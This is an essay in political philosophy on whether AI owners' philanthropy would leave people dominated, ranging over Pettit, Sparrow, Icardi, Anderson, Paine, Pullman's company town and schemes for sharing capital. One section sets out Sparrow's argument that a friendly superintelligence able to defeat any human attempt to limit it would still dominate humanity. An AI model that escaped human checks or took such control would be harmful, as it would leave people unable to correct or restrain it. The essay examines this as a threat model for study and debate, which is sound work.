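Lovett and Pettit disagree about when power is arbitrary. Lovett thinks power is not arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by effective rules, procedures or goals that everybody knows about. Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If Bob refuses to give her the key tonight, he is following her instructions. Suppose an AI owner sets up an independent foundation with published criteria and an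 appeals process, and cannot change any of it later. That would largely satisfy Lovett, even if the owner wrote every rule. Pettit would also want to know what say the recipients had.

The table sets out what various reforms would do to each part of domination by the owner.

| Reform | Dependence | Imbalance of power | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival donors | Lower, unless they back one another | Somewhat lower | Unchanged |
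| Payments large enough to save from | Lower once people have savings | Slightly lower | Unchanged |
| Irrevocable foundation with fixed rules | People still need the money | Lower, since the owner cannot stop it | Lower for Lovett; for Pettit, only if recipients share control |
| Legal right to the payments | People now depend on the state | Lower | Lower where courts and elections work |
| Recipients own part of the capital | Lower | Lower | Unchanged for anything the owner still gives |
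| Limit on the owner's wealth | Unchanged unless others receive the excess | Lower | Unchanged |

A legal right could make the state the new master. Pettit has a separate "tough-luck test" for this. Citizens who lose out from a law should be able to regard it as bad luck under a system they control equally with everyone else, with no reason to see it as the work of people hostile or indifferent to them. If a legislature cut everyone's payments after a fair vote, the recipients might be furious but could still regard it as tough luck, which they could not do if it cut only its critics' payments.

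### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if computers ever took control, we would survive at their sufferance. With luck, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Researchers who worry about this have often concentrated on the "Friendly AI problem", which is how to make sure that a superintelligent AI cares about human welfare. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that solving this problem would still leave us unfree. His argument can be set out as follows:

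1. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
2. Making it friendly would change what it wants to do to us, without changing what it could do.
3. Anything that can interfere in people's choices regardless of their interests, and that they cannot check, dominates them.
4. So a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humanity.
5. People under domination are unfree, however well their lives go.
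6. So a friendly superintelligent AI would make humanity unfree.

Sparrow takes premise 1 from his opponents, who want to make AI friendly because they doubt that anyone could control it. The argument is therefore a problem for them, but it is weaker against people who think humans could keep a reliable way to switch the AI off.

Sparrow thinks a friendly AI would give us only half of what we need even if it first asked what we wanted and then did it, like a civil service carrying out the decisions of a parliament. For power to be compatible with freedom, it must be "hostage to reason", which means that the powerful have to listen and that people can stop them if they remain unconvinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they could never overthrow the AI if premise 1 is true.

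A more ambitious reply is that engineers might build an AI certain never to want to harm us. Sparrow answers that it could still harm us if it did want to, so we would remain in its power. We would be free only if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could impose that constraint on a superintelligence, or that the result would count as a genuine agent. Making its motives unchangeable might also permanently build in a mistaken idea of what is good for us.

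He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", and it seems to be the weakest part of his argument. A kind master's power is worrying because he can turn cruel. If an AI could not turn hostile, it's hard to see how it would still have the power to harm us.

Sparrow concludes that a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. But he concedes that there may be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. Whether we are in such circumstances depends on how much freedom is worth compared with whatever the AI offers, which we can't determine from the theory of domination.

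### When a person owns the AI

Sparrow suspects that friendliness gets so much attention partly because of who pays for the research. Taking republican freedom seriously would raise questions about the funders' wealth and influence. He names Peter Thiel's foundation and Elon Musk among the donors to organisations in the field.

If an AI reliably obeys its owner, the owner is a more plausible master than the AI. *Digital Domination* discusses an argument by the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anybody. They think automated decisions could even reduce domination, because a program has no moods and doesn't get hungry or proud. But they add that a program may transmit the will of the people who made it, so those affected must be able to challenge its decisions. An AI owner could have software make the payments under published rules,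 but this would protect recipients only if he couldn't rewrite the rules at short notice.

Replacing the AI with a human owner makes premise 1 of Sparrow's argument much less plausible. A government can tax, sue or arrest an owner, and his property rights depend on other people enforcing them, so the law can limit his power in a way that it can't limit an uncontrollable AI's. But nobody can design an owner so that he never wants to do harm, and when he dies, his heirs may be less kind. If the owner commanded an AI that nobody could resist, premise 1 would be true of the two together, and the law would bind him only as long as he chose to obey it. Republicans therefore have reason to want legal limits in place before anyone has an AI like that.

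### Limits on wealth

Ordinary legal limits will not bind an owner who has too much influence over the people who write them. Icardi (2023) bases *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* on this point. Limitarianism is the view that there should be an upper limit on how much wealth any one person can have.

Icardi starts with a benevolent queen who treats all her subjects as equals. They have equal status only as long as she wants them to, so they are in her power and might later be in one another's. Icardi concludes that citizens' control over the state comes before everything else, and that it requires them to have equal opportunity to influence politics. Very rich people have much more opportunity than others because they can pay for campaigns, think tanks and media platforms.

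Campaign finance rules might stop some of this, but wealth can bring influence even if its owner never spends it on politics. A government considering a higher top tax rate has to think about whether the rich would move their capital abroad. Monitoring everything rich people spend could also seriously invade their privacy. Icardi borrows a comparison from the philosopher Christian Schemmel, who says that taking weapons away works better than letting people keep them and forbidding their use.

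Some republicans, such as John McCormick, would instead redesign democratic procedures to counter the rich and leave their fortunes alone. Whether that would work depends largely on whether Icardi is right that formal rules can do little against great wealth. For example, limits on political donations would not stop the rich from threatening to move their capital. Still, what better rules could achieve is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by country.

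Icardi's limit differs from that of the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who popularised limitarianism. Robeyns draws a "riches line" at the point where more money no longer helps a person flourish. Adelin-Costin Dumitru brought this line into republican theory, arguing that taking money above it violates nobody's rights. Icardi objects that people below the line may still be rich enough to dominate politics, and that some would happily give up a little flourishing to do so. She would set the limit where wealth gives its owner disproportionate political influence, and she thinks that point depends on how much other people have.

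Growth can change which limit is lower. Suppose Robeyns's riches line is $10 million and Icardi's limit, the point at which wealth becomes politically dangerous, is 20 times the average. Both figures are invented. If average wealth is $200,000, Icardi's limit is $4 million, so someone with $8 million is over it but still under Robeyns's line. If growth then raises the average to $20 million, Icardi's limit rises to $400 million, while Robeyns's line is now below average wealth unless ideas of flourishing have risen too. After the kind of growth Alexander imagines, everyone might be flourishing, but Icardi would still object to an owner with thousands of times more than anyone else.

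Deciding who sets the limit is a problem. If voters set it, the rich can use their influence to push it up. If somebody imposes it without a vote, it looks like another use of arbitrary power. Icardi answers that the limit is a precondition of democracy, much as equal access to political influence is, so imposing it protects citizens' control. That may be right for an ideal society, but she accepts that the limit could come far too late for the economic elites that already exist. She also says empirical research should determine how high the limit should be and whether it should apply to income, wealth or inheritance.

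Icardi thinks the power of corporations and lobbyists would probably need limits too, and this seems especially important for AI. A founder with special voting shares can control a company worth far more than his personal fortune. An owner whose wealth exceeds the limit could also give the excess to a charitable foundation that he runs, and still control the money.

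## Charity and inferior standing: the relational view

Suppose the owner did lose control of the foundation, its rules fixed every payment, and anyone who qualified could enforce her claim in court. Republicans would have few objections left. But if she could qualify only by proving that she has nothing to offer anybody, the rules would still rank her as inferior. Relational egalitarians object to this ranking. They think it is often what is wrong with living on charity, and that limiting the giver's power doesn't always remove it.

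### Letters from the State Equality Board

*What Is the Point of Equality?*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999), is the best-known statement of the relational view. Anderson was arguing against "luck egalitarianism", which holds that society should compensate people for undeserved bad luck. Arneson (1999), one of the philosophers she criticised, describes the luck egalitarian ideal as a society in which people's prospects differ only because of their own choices or faults.

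Anderson imagines a State Equality Board that puts this into practice and encloses a letter with each cheque. The Board tells the untalented that their abilities are "too meager to command much market value", so the productive will let them share what superior people have made. It tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than normal ones. The payments are insulting even though they come from a lawful state that cannot stop them on a whim. Leaving out the letter wouldn't help much, because people would still be claiming the money "in virtue of their inferiority to others". Anderson compares this to the Poor Laws, under which people could get relief only by accepting a lower status.

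She doesn't think all help is condescending. Compassion is a response to someone's suffering, whereas pity involves comparing that person with oneself and judging them worse off. The Red Cross acts on compassion when it treats wounded soldiers, including those who started the war. Compassion also ends when the suffering does, so an owner moved by it could end deprivation and feel no urge to share more.

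In an automated economy, nearly everyone could receive the letter to the untalented, which might make it less insulting. If machines outperform everybody, the owner's talents have no market value either, and an honest letter would say only that he held the right shares at the right time. It's hard to feel inferior for that reason, though people have long looked down on those with less money.

A luck egalitarian could also write a better letter, telling recipients that nobody deserved these gains and that the payment is their share. That letter expresses no pity, so Anderson's example seems to count more against certain reasons for paying people than against compensating them for bad luck. Her practical objection is harder to avoid. A board that pays only the blameless has to decide, for instance, whether a soldier who took up smoking in the army should have resisted harder. This gives applicants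 a reason to present themselves as helpless. A private charity that looks for the deserving poor creates the same incentive.

### Where relational egalitarians leave the republicans

Anderson agrees with Pettit that equals do not live at the mercy of one another's wills. But domination is only one of five kinds of oppression on a list she takes from the political theorist Iris Young. The others are exploitation, marginalization, status hierarchy and cultural imperialism. Members of a minority might have secure legal rights and still find that nobody will hire them or sit next to them. Anderson wants a society in which people owe one another reasons and nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

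T. M. Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), gives six reasons for objecting to inequality. It can humiliate people, give the rich too much control over others' lives, spoil equality of opportunity or make politics unfair. It can also result from a government neglecting some citizens' interests or from unfair economic institutions. Only the objection about control is close to the republican objection. A gift that nobody could withdraw would answer it, but the recipients might still be ashamed to need the gift, and the fortune behind it might come from unfair rules.

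Niko Kolodny disagrees with republicans more directly. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a complaint against being set beneath another person, whether in power, authority or the regard others show them. He thinks domination is the wrong explanation of this complaint because it is almost impossible to escape. Your neighbours could overpower you if enough of them joined forces, and any police force strong enough to stop them could overpower you too. A republican can reply that people who have never coordinated don't yet have a power over anyone. Two neighbours who could each ruin the other are in each other's power, but neither is beneath the other, so on Kolodny's view neither has this complaint.

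The owner in the society of one hundred is plainly above the other 99. Kolodny allows that some hierarchies are tolerable because something tempers them. A manager has authority over her staff only at work, they can leave, and they have the same vote as she does. It is harder to see what would temper the position of an owner who pays for everyone's food, housing and medicine, since his money would matter in most parts of their lives.

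### Relief as a debt

An older argument holds that the poor shouldn't have to ask for charity because the money is already theirs. Thomas Paine wrote *Agrarian Justice* in the winter of 1795–96. He started from the claim that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. Farmers made the land far more valuable and were entitled to the value they added. But nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, so landowners ended up with both, and everyone else lost an inheritance without compensation. Each landowner therefore owed the community a "ground-rent".

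Paine proposed to collect it when people died. He took the British prime minister's estimate that England's wealth came to £1,300 million and assumed that a thirtieth of it, about £43.3 million, changed hands by death each year. A tenth of that would go into a national fund, with another tenth of whatever passed to distant relatives or strangers:

$$0.1 \times 30 + 0.2 \times 13.33 \approx 5.67 \text{ million pounds a year}$$

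The fund would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich people would receive the money too, partly because it was their inheritance as well and partly "to prevent invidious distinctions". Nobody would have to prove they were poor, and people who didn't want the money could return it to the fund.

"It is not charity but a right", Paine wrote, "not bounty but justice, that I am pleading for." He didn't mind how rich anyone was, "provided that none be miserable in consequence of it". Like Frankfurt in his doctrine of sufficiency, Paine asks whether people have enough, but he also asks whether the rich man's property is why they don't.

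Mary Wollstonecraft had made a similar complaint in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792): "It is justice, not charity, that is wanting in the world!" She was writing mainly about women, whom law and custom left dependent on the kindness of fathers and husbands. She thought this dependence taught women to please men rather than develop their own reason, so a kinder husband would not have solved the problem.

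In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant observed that people can usually afford to be generous because an unjust government has favoured them, and that the same injustice makes others need their help. He wondered whether the rich man's gift then deserves to be called beneficence at all. It may resemble the return of stolen property, for which the owner owes the thief no thanks.

Whether this applies to AI owners depends on how they became rich. Someone who thinks their fortunes are fair payment for useful inventions will think they owe nothing. But Paine's argument doesn't assume that the owners stole anything. He blamed the system, not the present owners, who he said did wrong only if they opposed correcting it.

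### Who decides what the money is for

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli thinks that if rich people have benefited from injustice, for example through tax cuts that made public schools worse, they owe some of their money as repair. On her view, they have no discretion over that part of it. Similarly, a man who has your bicycle can't give it to an opera house, even if he sincerely believes that opera does more good.

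Donors usually assume they have discretion. SSIR's *The New Gilded Age Needs Civic Leaders, Not Just Philanthropists* (2026) notes that AI fortunes could add hundreds of billions of dollars to charitable giving, and that public debate has focused on which problems the donors should choose. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings objects to donors making so much of this choice, even if they are wise and acquired their wealth fairly.

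She objects partly to paternalism. In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), she argues that donors can treat people as inferiors by putting their own judgment in place of the recipients', even without coercing anyone. A charity that gives people groceries because it expects them to waste cash might be right about some of them. But it has taken over a decision that adults normally make for themselves, and poor people face this much more often than rich people.

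She also objects to donors' unequal influence over public matters. In a chapter of Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen's *Wealth and Power* (2023), she calls all large private giving "nondemocratic", because the public has no vote on it. It becomes "undemocratic", and objectionable, when it gives the rich outsized power over the aims of a society's institutions, or undermines aims that citizens have already chosen.

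Two of her cases show the difference. Andrew Carnegie generally paid to build public libraries but not to run them, so a library could last only if the town decided it was worth the money. When Detroit went bankrupt, charitable foundations helped rescue city workers' pensions on the condition that the city hand its art museum to an independent non-profit. The pensioners needed the money and the art was safe, but future voters in Detroit could no longer decide what to do with a collection the city had owned.

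According to Saunders-Hastings, Rob Reich defends foundations because they can pay for things majorities neglect, such as minority interests and long-term experiments. She accepts that this can support democracy but denies that good results are a sufficient excuse. Theodore Lechterman goes further in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), arguing that even if donors supplied essential services superbly, citizens would lose the chance to decide together how to provide them. If AI owners paid for every hospital, elections might no longer have much effect on health care.

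This criticism is weaker where governments don't do what voters want. A donor who defers to a legislature that lobbyists control isn't deferring to the public. Saunders-Hastings recognises the problem and discusses a narrow exception proposed by Abraham Singer, who would let companies use their excessive political influence to reduce that influence. By that standard, an AI owner could properly fund a campaign for limits on what AI owners spend on politics, but could not use the money to promote his own education policy, however good it was.

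### George Pullman's town

George Pullman made luxury railway carriages, and from 1880 his company built a town for its workers on the prairie south of Chicago. It had 8,203 residents by September 1884. The economist Richard Ely visited for ten days and, in *Pullman* (1885), admired the lawns, the architecture and the way managers lived next door to mechanics. Even the cheapest flats had running water and gas. The death rate was about seven per thousand a year, compared with about 15 in the rest of the surrounding township. That is a difference of roughly 64 deaths a year among 8,000 people, though the town probably wasn't responsible for all of it, because a place full of newly arrived workers will have fewer old and sick people than most.

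The company owned every house, shop and street. This is how the benefits compare with the decisions that residents didn't get to make:

| | What residents gained | What they could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Sound, clean homes with good drains | The rent, or whether they could stay, since the company could end any lease on ten days' notice |
| Property | Well-kept gardens and streets | Whether to buy a home in the town, which the company did not allow |
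| Work | Steady jobs, prompt pay, and full pay for most injured men | Wages, or whether to bargain through a union |
| Public life | A theatre, a library of 6,000 books for $3 a year, and a school board they elected, though all but one of its members were officers of Pullman companies | How to run the rest of the town, including its streets and fire service |
| Religion | A handsome stone church | Its rent, which no congregation could afford, so it stood empty |

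Ely heard many complaints, but nobody would make one under his own name. The town had no newspaper, and the men believed the company employed spies. The buttons on his wife's boots kept coming off, which gave him an excuse to visit several shoemakers and hear what they thought. He called the town "benevolent, well wishing feudalism" and said of the resident that "everything is done for him, nothing by him".

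The Pullman company expected a return of at least 6% on what it spent on its town. Its defenders told Ely that this made the project more philanthropic, because other employers would copy a profitable town but not a gift. The company's later defence, *The Strike at Pullman*, pointed out that it had no stake in the shops and that residents could buy wherever they liked.

During the depression of 1893, the company cut wages by about 25% on average but didn't lower rents, according to the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike*. At the pay and rent Ely had recorded, a mechanic earning $2.50 a day for 26 days a month made $65 and paid $17 for a five-room cottage. A 25% pay cut would have reduced what he had left after rent from $48 to $31.75, or by about a third. Ely had thought rents were about three-fifths of Chicago's, but the commission put them 20 to 25% above Chicago's for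 similar housing, leaving aside the scenery and sanitation. The two estimates were made a decade apart and may not compare the same kinds of homes.

The company was short of work and took some contracts below cost. It said this was to keep its men employed, though the United States Strike Commission thought it was mainly protecting its own business. In the year to July 1894, its wage bill fell by 38%, from $7.2 million to $4.5 million, while dividends rose from $2.5 million to $2.9 million, according to the commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*. The workers joined the American Railway Union and voted to strike in May. When asked to accept arbitration, the company replied that there was nothing to arbitrate. The union began a national boycott of Pullman cars in June, federal troops entered Chicago in July, and the workers had lost by August, according to Snapshots of the Past's *Jane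 Addams, George Pullman, and King Lear*. Afterwards, men who wanted work had to leave the union, according to the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890*.

The commission believed that rents had caused no complaint before June 1893. Ely's visit suggests instead that people with ten-day leases had kept their complaints to themselves.

### What Jane Addams saw in King Lear

Most of what Ely disliked about the town would also trouble a republican, since the company could evict or dismiss anyone and everyone knew it. Jane Addams, who ran a centre for poor immigrants in Chicago, noticed a different problem. In "A Modern Lear", a mid-1890s speech published in 1912 and reprinted by the Catt Center, she compared Pullman to Shakespeare's king, who gives away his kingdom and is enraged when his daughter Cordelia won't make a show of her gratitude.

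Addams believed that Pullman sincerely wanted to give his men good surroundings at first. But he assumed he knew what they needed, and gradually came to care more about feeling benevolent than about whether the town suited them. The theatre was beautiful but too expensive for theatre companies that depended on mechanics buying tickets. He encouraged gratitude to himself instead of a sense of responsibility to the community. He spent a million dollars making a swamp healthy for his workers, but later refused to talk to them for ten minutes. Addams concluded that philanthropists do great harm as long as they are "good to people" rather than "with them".

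If Pullman had granted 20-year leases at fixed rents and the courts had enforced them, his tenants would have been much safer from him. But they would still have lived in a town that one man had designed to improve them, without anyone asking what they wanted. Addams could still have given much the same speech, and the criticism that would have remained is the part that belongs to the relational view.

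Addams also criticized the workers, comparing them to Cordelia, who is cold to her father. She thought they showed a "fatal lack of generosity" to the company. If they won by simply taking possession, they would resemble Lear's older daughters, who treat the kingdom as theirs alone and throw him out. She wanted the workers' emancipation to include their employer.

Pullman is an imperfect model for an AI owner who only gives. He needed his tenants' labour and wanted their rent, and Addams thought the fixed return was one reason the town could not adapt when wages fell. An owner who wanted nothing back could have cut rents to zero in 1893. But he could also have ignored the tenants more easily, since they would have had no work to withhold.

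In October 1898, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, with three judges dissenting, that the company's charter gave it no power to own the town. The majority accepted that the company's motives may have been partly benevolent, but held that a town belonging entirely to one corporation was incompatible with American institutions.

### Help that demeans nobody

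Some ways of helping people seem to avoid these problems, which is a problem for the view that dependence on others is itself degrading. In a mutual aid society, members pay in when they can and draw out when they need to, all under the same rules, so receiving help doesn't indicate a person's rank. Some of Pullman's workers tried to set up such a fund to insure one another against accidents, but the company discouraged it. But mutual aid is limited by what the members have. The 99 people with an income of 10 could pool their money to protect one another from bad luck, and their average income would still be 10.

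Anonymous giving removes the benefactor who expects thanks. Kant recommended it because he thought that depending on someone's generosity is humbling and that donors should try to spare people this. If there are many possible donors, the recipient doesn't know whom to flatter. But in the society of one hundred, only one person could have sent the money. Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to find out who is influencing what, so it can reduce humiliation while making Saunders-Hastings's problem worse.

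Unconditional cash does better because recipients don't have to plead for it or prove that they deserve it, and they can spend it on what they think best. If everyone receives it, as in Paine's plan, it doesn't even identify anyone as poor. Anderson objects that the level of one version of unconditional income would depend on how much money it takes to get the least willing people to work. If they loved leisure, the payment would have to be low, which would hurt parents who stay at home to look after children. Full automation would remove most of this worry, because nobody would need to be given an incentive to work.

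A private donor who sends everyone cash still decides how much to send and when to stop. But that is largely the republican complaint again, with Kolodny's addition that the donor ranks above the recipients because he has this power and they have nothing like it. The relational view adds most where help comes with conditions, tests of merit or an expectation of gratitude. Where it comes with none of these, a recipient may have good reason to fear losing the money but little reason to feel insulted by it. (Whether recipients do feel better about such payments is a question for experiments.)

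Even demeaning help may be worth taking. If a decent life in the society of one hundred costs 15, a recipient who refuses the owner's gift on principle is left with 10, which is too little. Some people also need care for reasons unrelated to equality. Course notes from Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* suggest that Anderson should admit that there are humanitarian reasons to look after terminally ill patients, whom no treatment could restore to full participation in society. Her account of compassion seems to allow this.

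So the relational view gives a starving person no reason to turn down food, but it gives donors a reason to change how they offer it, and other people a reason to want something better than donations. Ely reached a similar position on Pullman. Many residents who left in annoyance came back because they couldn't find such good housing anywhere else, and Ely didn't want to knock the town down. He wanted residents to have a share in running it, and pointed to the French town of Guise, where a manufacturer named Godin had built a "Social Palace" for his workers, who elected committees to manage it.

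## Giving people rights over the capital

In 1880 Godin went further than elected committees and turned his firm into a cooperative association, which his workers gradually acquired and kept until 1968. The managers at Guise then answered to the people who owned the business, whereas at Pullman a kinder manager could have lowered the rents and his successor could have raised them again.

People in an automated economy could ask for an enforceable claim to part of the income, or for ownership of some of the machines, rather than rely on the owners' generosity. Trammell and Ho rank philanthropy last for control over capital, with UBI just above it and three other schemes higher. In a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares and uses the returns to pay citizens or provide services. Universal basic capital gives each person assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies.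 Under the scheme that gives the most control, citizens would own robots and factories outright and have a device for switching them off.

| Scheme | Who decides what people receive | Who can stop it | What recipients can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor | Plead, or criticise the donor in public |
| UBI | The legislature | The legislature, by changing the law | Vote, campaign, and sue officials who withhold what the law grants |
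| Sovereign wealth fund | The legislature, within what the fund earns | The legislature, or companies that stop paying dividends | All of the above, and press the fund's managers to use its votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Company directors | Company directors, but only for all shareholders at once | Vote their shares, sue as shareholders, and sell if the rules allow it |
| Capital with an off switch | The owners of each machine, by bargaining over its use | Anyone able to seize or disable the machine | Switch it off |

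### From gifts to off switches

Philanthropy could in theory be stable. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who value one another's cooperation and will cooperate only with those who make a yearly gift to everybody else, so an owner who stopped giving would lose his business partners. They don't know of anyone who proposes relying on this arrangement, which a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end. The recipients would have no part in the bargain and could do nothing if the owners changed it.

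A UBI might rest on a similar understanding, because rich people pay their taxes partly out of fear of a legal system that other taxpayers fund. Carvalho's worry about elites who no longer need workers applies here and has some historical support. Democracy and the welfare state developed when owners needed literate workers crowded into cities, which also made it easier for workers to organise. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it doesn't value much, especially the old. This is only partly reassuring, because the old vote in large numbers and most of the people paying for them expect to be old one day.

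A sovereign wealth fund lets the state influence companies by voting as a shareholder as well as by passing laws. The fund also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where a tax may not reach it. Universal basic capital gives people these advantages directly rather than through the state. The off switch is meant to provide the kind of leverage that workers get from a strike. It would involve fitting destruction devices to critical infrastructure, which Trammell and Ho say would carry immense risks if done wrong. They include the idea mainly to show how far control could go.

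They also warn that the ranking is not exact. A democratic fund that votes a large block of shares aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinate.

In the society of one hundred, suppose the owner's 9,010 comes from a single company, and the other 99 receive a tenth of its shares. They each get 9.1 a year, as they did from the 10% gift, and the Gini is again 0.801. But every share earns the same dividend, so the owner can't stop paying them without also giving up his own dividends. He could still cheat by taking the profits as salary, so the 99 need courts that protect small shareholders.

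Courts have enforced shareholders' rights against the people who control a company. In 1919 the Supreme Court of Michigan ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million after the Dodge brothers, who held a tenth of the shares, sued. Henry Ford had wanted to spend the profits on cheaper cars and more jobs, so the Dodges were using their rights to oppose a benevolent use of the money.

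With 90% of the votes, the owner would otherwise run the company as he liked. The 99 need more than half the shares to outvote him. If they held exactly half, each of them would have about 55.5 a year, and the Gini would be 0.44, close to the American figure today. Every share transferred to them improves welfare, but control shifts only when they hold about half.

### A republican right to an income

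Many supporters of UBI would accept much less than that. In a 2007 essay, "A Republican Right to Basic Income?", Pettit argued for an income without ownership. He wanted a justification that would survive changes in the facts, which it might not if the only reason for paying people were that it made them happier. He argued that republicanism provides one, because people who cannot afford to leave an employer are in that employer's power. The income has to be a right for the same reason, since people who received it at someone's discretion would be in that person's power.

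Pettit set aside the worries that too many people would stop working and that workers would resent supporting them. Full automation makes both worries much less serious. But it changes what the income is for, since there may be few employers left to walk away from. The income would still protect people from a violent partner or a bullying patron.

The political theorist Robert Jubb (2008) argues in *Basic Income, Republican Freedom, and Effective Market Power* that people are free in a market if they can either leave it or have effective power within it, and that a basic income is not sufficient for republican freedom. His point seems stronger in an automated economy. A person with a secure basic income can refuse to deal with any particular seller, but if five owners control all the housing and medicine, she has to buy them on terms that one of those owners will accept.

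Paine's claim that the money is an inheritance leads to a different kind of right. A modern version is the AI Pledge for Humanity, with more than 1,000 signatories, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It describes UBI as "the rightful dividend from our shared technological inheritance", on the grounds that everyone's writing, art and taxes went into AI. The two justifications disagree about the amount. Pettit's argument requires enough for people to have no need to defer to anyone, and that might not rise much as the economy grows. An heir to the technology can demand a share of whatever it earns, and the pledge accordingly wants a dividend that grows with productivity. (The signatories promise to put some of their AI earnings towards this goal. Until a legislature acts, recipients can't enforce any of it.)

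### A property-owning democracy

The British economist James Meade thought that property should be shared as well as income. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he imagined an economy in which a few rich people owned very profitable automated industries that needed hardly any workers. Everyone else would compete for jobs as butlers and kitchen maids. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". A welfare state could tax the owners to pay benefits, but it would have to keep taxes very high year after year, and the owners would still own the industries. Meade wanted to break up large inheritances and help people with little property acquire more.

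The American philosopher John Rawls borrowed Meade's term for this, a "property-owning democracy", and contrasted it with welfare-state capitalism. In a welfare state, a small class can own nearly all productive property as long as the government later helps those who lose out. Rawls thought this class would come to dominate politics, and that the people receiving help might become a discouraged underclass living permanently on benefits. A property-owning democracy spreads wealth and skills widely from the start, so fewer people need help later.

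Rawls's plan relies on education as well as property. If full automation made people's skills worthless in the market, the plan would have to rely entirely on property, such as shares and equipment.

Rawls also allowed that a just society could own its productive assets in common, so he didn't settle the choice between individual shares and a public fund. Meade didn't settle it either. In the late 1980s he suggested that the state acquire about half of the nation's capital and pay the returns to citizens as a "social dividend", without running the companies. He called this "topsy-turvy" nationalisation because it reversed the usual result, in which the government managed an industry but received little profit from it.

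Trammell and Ho give some reasons why it might not be enough to send people cash instead and let them buy shares if they want them. People brought up to live on wages may save too little. A large fund can invest in private companies that don't take small investors, and it can coordinate its votes. A person who buys a voting share also protects people who didn't buy one, by making it harder for a few owners to control everything. People left to themselves will therefore buy too few. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' belief that an armed citizen protects the neighbours too.

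### Shares that people can sell

The same reasoning counts against letting people sell their shares. Suppose the 99 together hold 60% of the company, about 0.6% each, and the owner holds 40%. If 17 of them sell to the owner, he has a majority, and the other 82 have lost control of the company without selling anything. The 17 have an understandable reason to sell, since a single vote out of 99 almost never decides anything and the money could buy a house.

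Russia is the usual cautionary example. Between 1992 and 1994 the government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which people could sell or exchange for shares in state companies. Inflation had wiped out their savings, so many sold their vouchers cheaply, while others entrusted theirs to investment funds that disappeared. Within a few years, a handful of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies.

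But the sale of vouchers explains only part of this. At most firms, managers and workers obtained large stakes on favourable terms. In 1995 the government also handed stakes in some of the largest oil and metals companies to well-connected bankers as security for loans it never repaid, and a ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped that.

The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue who wanted to forbid sales of galaxies would also bar people from borrowing against their shares or leasing them out for a thousand years, since either could amount to a sale. Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security pensions, and Trammell and Ho mention that a UBI could carry the same restriction.

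Shares with such a restriction exist too. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 set up corporations to hold land and money for Alaska Natives, and gave each person who enrolled shares that they could not sell for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban indefinitely but allowed the shareholders of any corporation to vote to lift it. This is a neat answer to the problem of the 17 sellers, because it makes selling a group decision. The Act dealt less well with children born after it passed, who received no shares unless they inherited some or existing shareholders voted to include them. Any scheme that hands out capital once has this problem, which gets worse the longer people live.

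Inalienable shares have drawbacks even for those who hold them. A woman who can't sell her share can't use it to pay for urgent treatment, and she can't get rid of it if she thinks the directors are incompetent. If the share is in one AI company, it may become worthless when a competitor builds a better model. A share in an index fund would reduce that risk. The other two drawbacks come from the ban on selling, which ensures that nobody, including her, can take away her future income.

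### Taxing capital and its costs

The capital given to some people has to come from others, so Trammell and Patel would start with a capital tax whose rate rises steeply with wealth. They considered taxing spending instead, since people eventually spend most of what they invest, but the rich could put off spending until a government lowered the tax. More importantly, they think ownership will stay widespread only if capital is redistributed. If widespread ownership didn't matter, they say, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

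They would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived as long as they planned, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing the living would.

In today's economy, a tax that reduces saving makes a country somewhat poorer, but new technology still sets its long-run rate of growth. When machines can build more machines, growth comes from reinvestment, and less saving means permanently slower growth. In a simple version, capital earns a return *r*, owners reinvest a fraction *s* of what they keep, the government takes a fraction *τ* of their income, and recipients spend all they get. The economy then grows each year at the rate

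$$g = s\,(1-\tau)\,r$$

The results below assume an invented return of 30% and owners who reinvest nine-tenths of what they keep. Incomes are multiples of today's total income.

| Tax on capital income | Yearly growth | Total income after 10 years | Recipients' income after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 10.9 | 0 |
| 10% | 24.3% | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 20.25% | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Recipients are better off with the higher tax for about 28 years. After that they get more from the lower tax, because a smaller share of a much larger economy is worth more. By then, they would receive about 44 times today's total income under either tax. Someone who cares about distributive equality or the owners' power would still choose 25%, and someone who thinks more income matters little once people have enough would give the loss little weight. Growth would slow by less if recipients got capital and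 reinvested some of the returns.

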